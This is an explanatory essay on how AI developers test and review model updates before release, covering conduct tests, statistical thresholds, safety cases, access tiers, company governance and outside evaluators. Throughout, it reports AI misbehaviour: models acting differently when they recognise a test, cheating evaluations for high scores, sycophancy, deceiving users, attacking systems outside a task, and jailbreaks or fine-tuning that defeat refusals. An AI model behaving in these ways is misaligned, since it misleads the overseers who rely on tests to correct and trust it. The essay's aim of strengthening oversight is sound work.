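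A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, and it is hard to predict whether it will behave better or worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being tested. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, which is encouraging for comparing versions. But a fixed limit on the test failure rate is less reliable, because that rate differed from the one in real use.

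Chance makes a fixed limit even harder to apply. Suppose a gate blocks any model that misbehaves in more than 5% of 200 independent test tasks. It would block a model with a true rate of 4% about 18% of the time, and pass one with a true rate of 6% about a third of the time. More tasks would reduce these errors. Detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 1% to 2% with 80% reliability takes about 1,800 tasks per version, while detecting a change as large as GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement in computer use takes about 70.

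Most tests of this kind would miss rare failures. A model could complete 3,000 runs without failing and still have a failure rate of 0.1%. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, that rate would produce 500,000 bad conversations a week. OpenAI therefore also watches for misbehaviour during training and internal use, replays real conversations with new models, and has AI agents search for conditions under which a model will misbehave. Each method has gaps. For instance, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and a model may notice that a replayed conversation is artificial.

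These problems are a stronger argument against treating a conduct score as a precise measurement than against testing at all. Some differences are much larger than the noise, so reviewers can see them without a precise threshold. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often models cheat to get a high score without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

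### A standard conduct test for every update

Alternatively, a developer could run the same conduct tests on every update, however capable it is. The developer then wouldn't have to predict which updates will behave badly. Neither OpenAI with GPT-4o nor the researchers who studied fine-tuning could have relied on such a prediction.

OpenAI already tests small updates for some kinds of unsafe behavior. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The same headings appear in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a point release called GPT-6.1 Terra. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The remaining question is what should happen when an update does badly on these tests.

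A regression should send the update to a fuller review, but because it may be noise, only a serious or confirmed one should block the update automatically. As with capability, the developer should compare the update with the reviewed baseline and set its margins in advance. It should also keep a few absolute limits for severe misconduct, such as attacking systems outside the task, because a rule based only on comparison would pass an update that is no worse than a bad baseline.

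The more tests a developer runs, the more likely a false alarm becomes. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. If the developer repeats each failed test on new tasks and acts only on a second failure, that chance falls to about 5%. But a test with an 80% chance of catching a real decline would catch it both times only 64% of the time, so the developer would need larger samples to compensate.

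The choice of tests matters more than the arithmetic. A set that would have caught the cases above needs:

- ordinary conversations, including emotional ones, to catch a change like GPT-4o's;
- long tasks with tools, where Anthropic's model misbehaved although its chat answers were good;
- dangerous requests and known jailbreaks, to check that refusals have survived;
- tasks that the model cannot finish honestly, to see whether it admits this.

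Developers will have to add tests as they discover new failures. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy until after a sycophantic model had reached the public. More recently it added a test called "Blocker Deception", which appears in the October update and in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) but not in the September card for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that adds a test should also run it on the baseline, or it won't know whether the update is worse. It should also withhold some tasks from the people who train the model, which would partly answer Greenblatt's objection.

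A fixed set will still miss faults that nobody has thought of. In the GPT-4o case, the only useful warning before launch came from testers who had spent time talking to the model. They could not name the problem, but after two days of public use OpenAI saw that they had been right. A developer should therefore let experienced testers send an update to review without naming the fault or proving it with a score. Their impressions will sometimes be wrong, which will delay some harmless updates by a few days.

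## How much review should each update get, and who decides?

The tests used to decide on a release can take from a few hours to many months. A developer that releases a model about once a month can't run the longest ones every time, so it has to decide how much testing each update needs and how much of an earlier review it can reuse. Someone also needs the authority to decide that the review is enough.

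### Automated tests for every model, deeper studies for some

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with indicative thresholds, on every covered model. If the results are worrying or hard to interpret, the Safety Advisory Group can order a deep dive.

OpenAI also wants periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. A developer that ordered deep dives only after high scores could discover false alarms but would miss dangerous models that scored low. It should therefore sometimes order a deep dive for an update that passed, preferably chosen at random.

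OpenAI can also reuse safeguards from earlier deployments, along with the stress tests behind them. The safeguards are easier to reuse than the tests, because testers measured how well the safeguards worked with the old model. For example, a filter that screens requests before they reach the model can stay unchanged. But if the new model understands coded requests that the old one could not follow, attackers can use those requests to get past the filter, and the earlier tests would not have shown this.

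### When an earlier safety argument still holds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a way to keep one up to date as a model changes. The method borrows from the self-driving car industry, where developers can write the argument in a form that software can check and attach measurable indicators to its claims. If an indicator leaves its permitted range, the software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide what to revise. OpenAI's framework contains some possible indicators, such as how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak.

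For a modified model, the developer would list the claims in the baseline's safety case and retest those that the change could affect. The table applies this to four claims about misuse. The first comes from capability tests, and the other three are claim types from OpenAI's framework.

| Claim | New weights | New tools | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the dangerous ability | Retest | Retest | Retest if the new users can fine-tune it |
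| Users cannot get past its refusals | Retest | Retest | Retest, because more people will try |
| Monitoring stops misuse in time | Retest on the new model's answers | Retest on its actions with the tools | Check that the reviewers can cope |
| The people with access will not misuse it | Carry over | Carry over, unless the tools attract different users | Argue again from the start |

Carrying over an argument from an earlier review saves only some of the work, because new weights can affect almost any claim about what the model knows or does. For example, nobody can show from the design that the model's capabilities in biology are unchanged. The parts of the argument that carry over best concern things outside the model, such as identity checks, the security of the weights and the analysis of how an attacker might proceed.

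Some claims also depend on the model indirectly. Suppose a developer takes two hours to block an account after its monitor raises an alarm. If the updated model runs three times as fast, an attacker can get three times as much done in those two hours, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If a safety case has ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of still holding after an update, the whole argument has only about a 60% chance of still holding.

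In September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as something to build towards, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Updates can have the same problem. A developer can retest every claim on its list and still miss a danger that isn't listed because the old model didn't have it. The short check should therefore include some tests that aren't based on the old model's safety argument.

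### Limiting access instead of refusing release

A developer that isn't satisfied with an update's safeguards can limit the full version to a restricted group and give the public a version with more safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Fable widely and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a restricted group. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

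Limited access lets security researchers look for flaws before attackers have the same tool. It also puts the developer at less of a disadvantage than waiting does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

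Moving a model from one access level to another can require a review even if the weights stay the same, because the safety argument changes. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model to attempt a serious attack. A group of 1,000 users would contain 0.01 such people on average, even without vetting, so the developer might accept weak refusals. A group of ten million would include about 100. To keep the expected number of unhindered attackers at 0.01, refusals and monitoring would have to stop 99.99% of them. The evidence that justified the restricted release is almost no help in judging whether they could.

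A restricted group can also grow gradually. If a developer doubles it every month, it will be more than 1,000 times as large after ten months, though no single expansion looked dramatic. The developer should compare the group's size and membership with those at the last review, just as it compares the model with the reviewed baseline.

Access limits don't work for published weights, and they can fail if an attacker steals a trusted user's account. They also do little about a model's own misconduct, since a model can attack something it shouldn't while doing a task for a trustworthy user. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were of this kind, so restricting access to approved customers would not have fixed them.

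### Three hypothetical updates

Suppose a developer rated its baseline High in biology and below High in cybersecurity. The baseline scored 45% on a cyber test with an indicative threshold of 60%. The developer now wants to release three updates.

The first is a quantised copy that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. It runs faster and costs a quarter as much to use. Its weights have changed, so it gets a short check. A paired test on about 1,550 questions rules out a gain of two points in biology, and the cyber score is no higher. But when testers send 1,000 dangerous requests to each version, the baseline answers 10 and the copy answers 30, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The developer can carry over its conclusions about capability but not about refusals. It then repairs the refusals or strengthens the filters around the model, and tests again.

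The copy is no more capable per attempt, but its lower price also matters because an attacker who could afford 20 attempts with the baseline can afford 80 with the copy. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 18% to 55%. The developer should therefore reconsider its limits on use, though none of this requires an in-depth review.

Another update refreshes the model's knowledge and leaves its average score across ten tests unchanged. Nine scores fall by 2 points each, and the cyber score rises by 18, to 63%. A developer that looked only at the average would release the model, missing that it had crossed the indicative threshold and needed a deep dive in cybersecurity, with expert attackers and a better harness. Biology would need only the short check, provided that the check found no gain there and the model still refused harmful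 requests.

The developer could release the refresh before the deep dive ends if it treats the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, applies the matching safeguards and limits the strongest cyber abilities to vetted users. A score slightly below the 60% threshold would also be inconclusive. If the refresh had scored 58% on 200 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its true score would be about 64%.

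The last update needs the most work of the three. The developer leaves the baseline's weights unchanged but lets customers fine-tune them. Comparisons with the baseline will show no difference because the model is the same, but the developer can no longer rely on refusals that customers can train away. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with ten examples. OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning as a change that can make old reports inapplicable.

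Testers should start the review by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would and measuring what it can then do. The developer also has to show that its remaining protections work, such as screening the training data, filtering the answers and checking customers' identities. Screening alone won't be enough, because ordinary training data can weaken refusals too. The developer could open the service to 50 vetted customers first, run automated refusal tests on every model they make, and study a sample of those models more closely. The full review would then cover the service as a whole, since the developer can't repeat it for each customer.

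### Who makes the decision inside the company?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the framework covers unclear cases, has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew, and the chair makes the group's final decisions. The leadership can also decide without the group, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster".

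The board's safety committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but this is a weak check on exemptions. Each covered model gets a Capabilities Report, which the committee can ask to see. If a product team never considered an update covered, there may be no report to request. To check exemptions, the committee would need a list of every exempt update, with the reason for each. OpenAI also lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits, and any employee can report a suspected violation.

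Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to proceed and had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust's newer powers over outside reviews of Risk Reports give it more information but don't let it stop a release. Its main influence is indirect, because it helps choose the board.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

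In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken quite different approaches.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. Other evaluators have less freedom. Those at the lowest of three levels, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to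 publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* give each a narrow task. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a later study in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That study comes closest to the question of which updates OpenAI exempts.

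thezvi welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge, partly because no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of them can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

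In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticized Anthropic's arrangement, arguing that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. This is a good reason not to treat their silence about an update as approval. It is a weaker objection to having them audit exemptions, which is a much smaller job than auditing the whole company.

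Outside reviewers have already disagreed with a developer's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date, and by then Anthropic had released the 5.1 pair and Opus 5.5.

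Readers also can't fully check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes checking harder, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that this work was separate from the new embedded scheme, so the redactions don't show how Anthropic will treat the embedded team.

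None of the reported terms lets an evaluator at either company stop a release.

### Can a developer judge its own exemptions?

Companies lose money when a review delays a product, and the people who decide whether an update needs one work for those companies. Even honest people more easily accept an argument for skipping a review when the evidence is unclear and a launch date depends on it. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

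Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the rival and acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic has written that testing under policies like its own is "insufficient" because it relies on the decisions of single private companies.

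The easiest remedy is for developers to publish the reason for every exemption, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.1 in a short addendum. A useful notice would name the baseline, describe the change, give the results of the short check and identify who approved the exemption. The developer could leave out confidential details and still commit itself to a reason that later evidence might contradict.

Published reasons can be wrong or incomplete, so an outside auditor should examine some of them with full access to the evidence. Suppose a developer exempts ten updates in a year and an auditor chooses three at random. If the developer wrongly exempted one, the auditor has a 30% chance of choosing it. If it wrongly exempted five, the chance of choosing at least one is 92%. A small random audit is therefore likely to expose frequent mistakes but could easily miss a single one. To improve the chance of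 catching it, the auditor should also review the riskiest exemptions.

The auditor's independence matters as much as the sample. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, says that METR does not accept payment for its assessments. But METR still needs developers to give it access, and a developer embarrassed by an assessment could decline to renew the arrangement.

Full reviews on fixed dates don't depend on anyone's decision about a particular update. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example. METR assessed companies, including their most capable internal models, and designed the exercise to repeat periodically, whatever the companies had released. A review like this would eventually cover an update that a developer had wrongly exempted, but it only works if the developer publishes the dates in advance. Tech Trenches makes this point about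 Anthropic's recent decision to delay a training run, because nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule.

Amodei (2026) now wants the law to go further, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes mandatory testing and auditing among his principles for legislation. Government agencies or authorised auditors could block a model whose risk they found unacceptable, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. This would take the final decision away from the company, but developers would still decide which of their modified models were exempt unless the law also specified which ones auditors must see.

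### What review costs at the current pace

The developer in the earlier example makes 12 updates a year and pays $50,000 for a short check or $10 million for a full review. Suppose an in-depth review of one danger costs $2 million. Fully reviewing every update would cost $120 million a year. If each full review took six weeks, they would add up to 72 weeks of reviewing a year, so reviews would overlap and compete for the same experts.

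With tiers, the developer could do a short check on all 12 updates, three deep dives, and two full reviews on fixed dates. That would cost $26.6 million, less than a quarter as much. Most of the money would go to the two full reviews, so doing fewer short checks would save almost nothing.

Saving money this way means finding mistakes later. With a full review every six months, a wrongly exempted update would be in use for three months on average before the next review began. Quarterly reviews would halve that time but cost another $20 million a year. The right interval also depends on how fast the models are changing. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's account of METR's findings. If that is right, six months now covers about as much progress as a year did then, and a developer that wants the same protection has to review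 twice as often.
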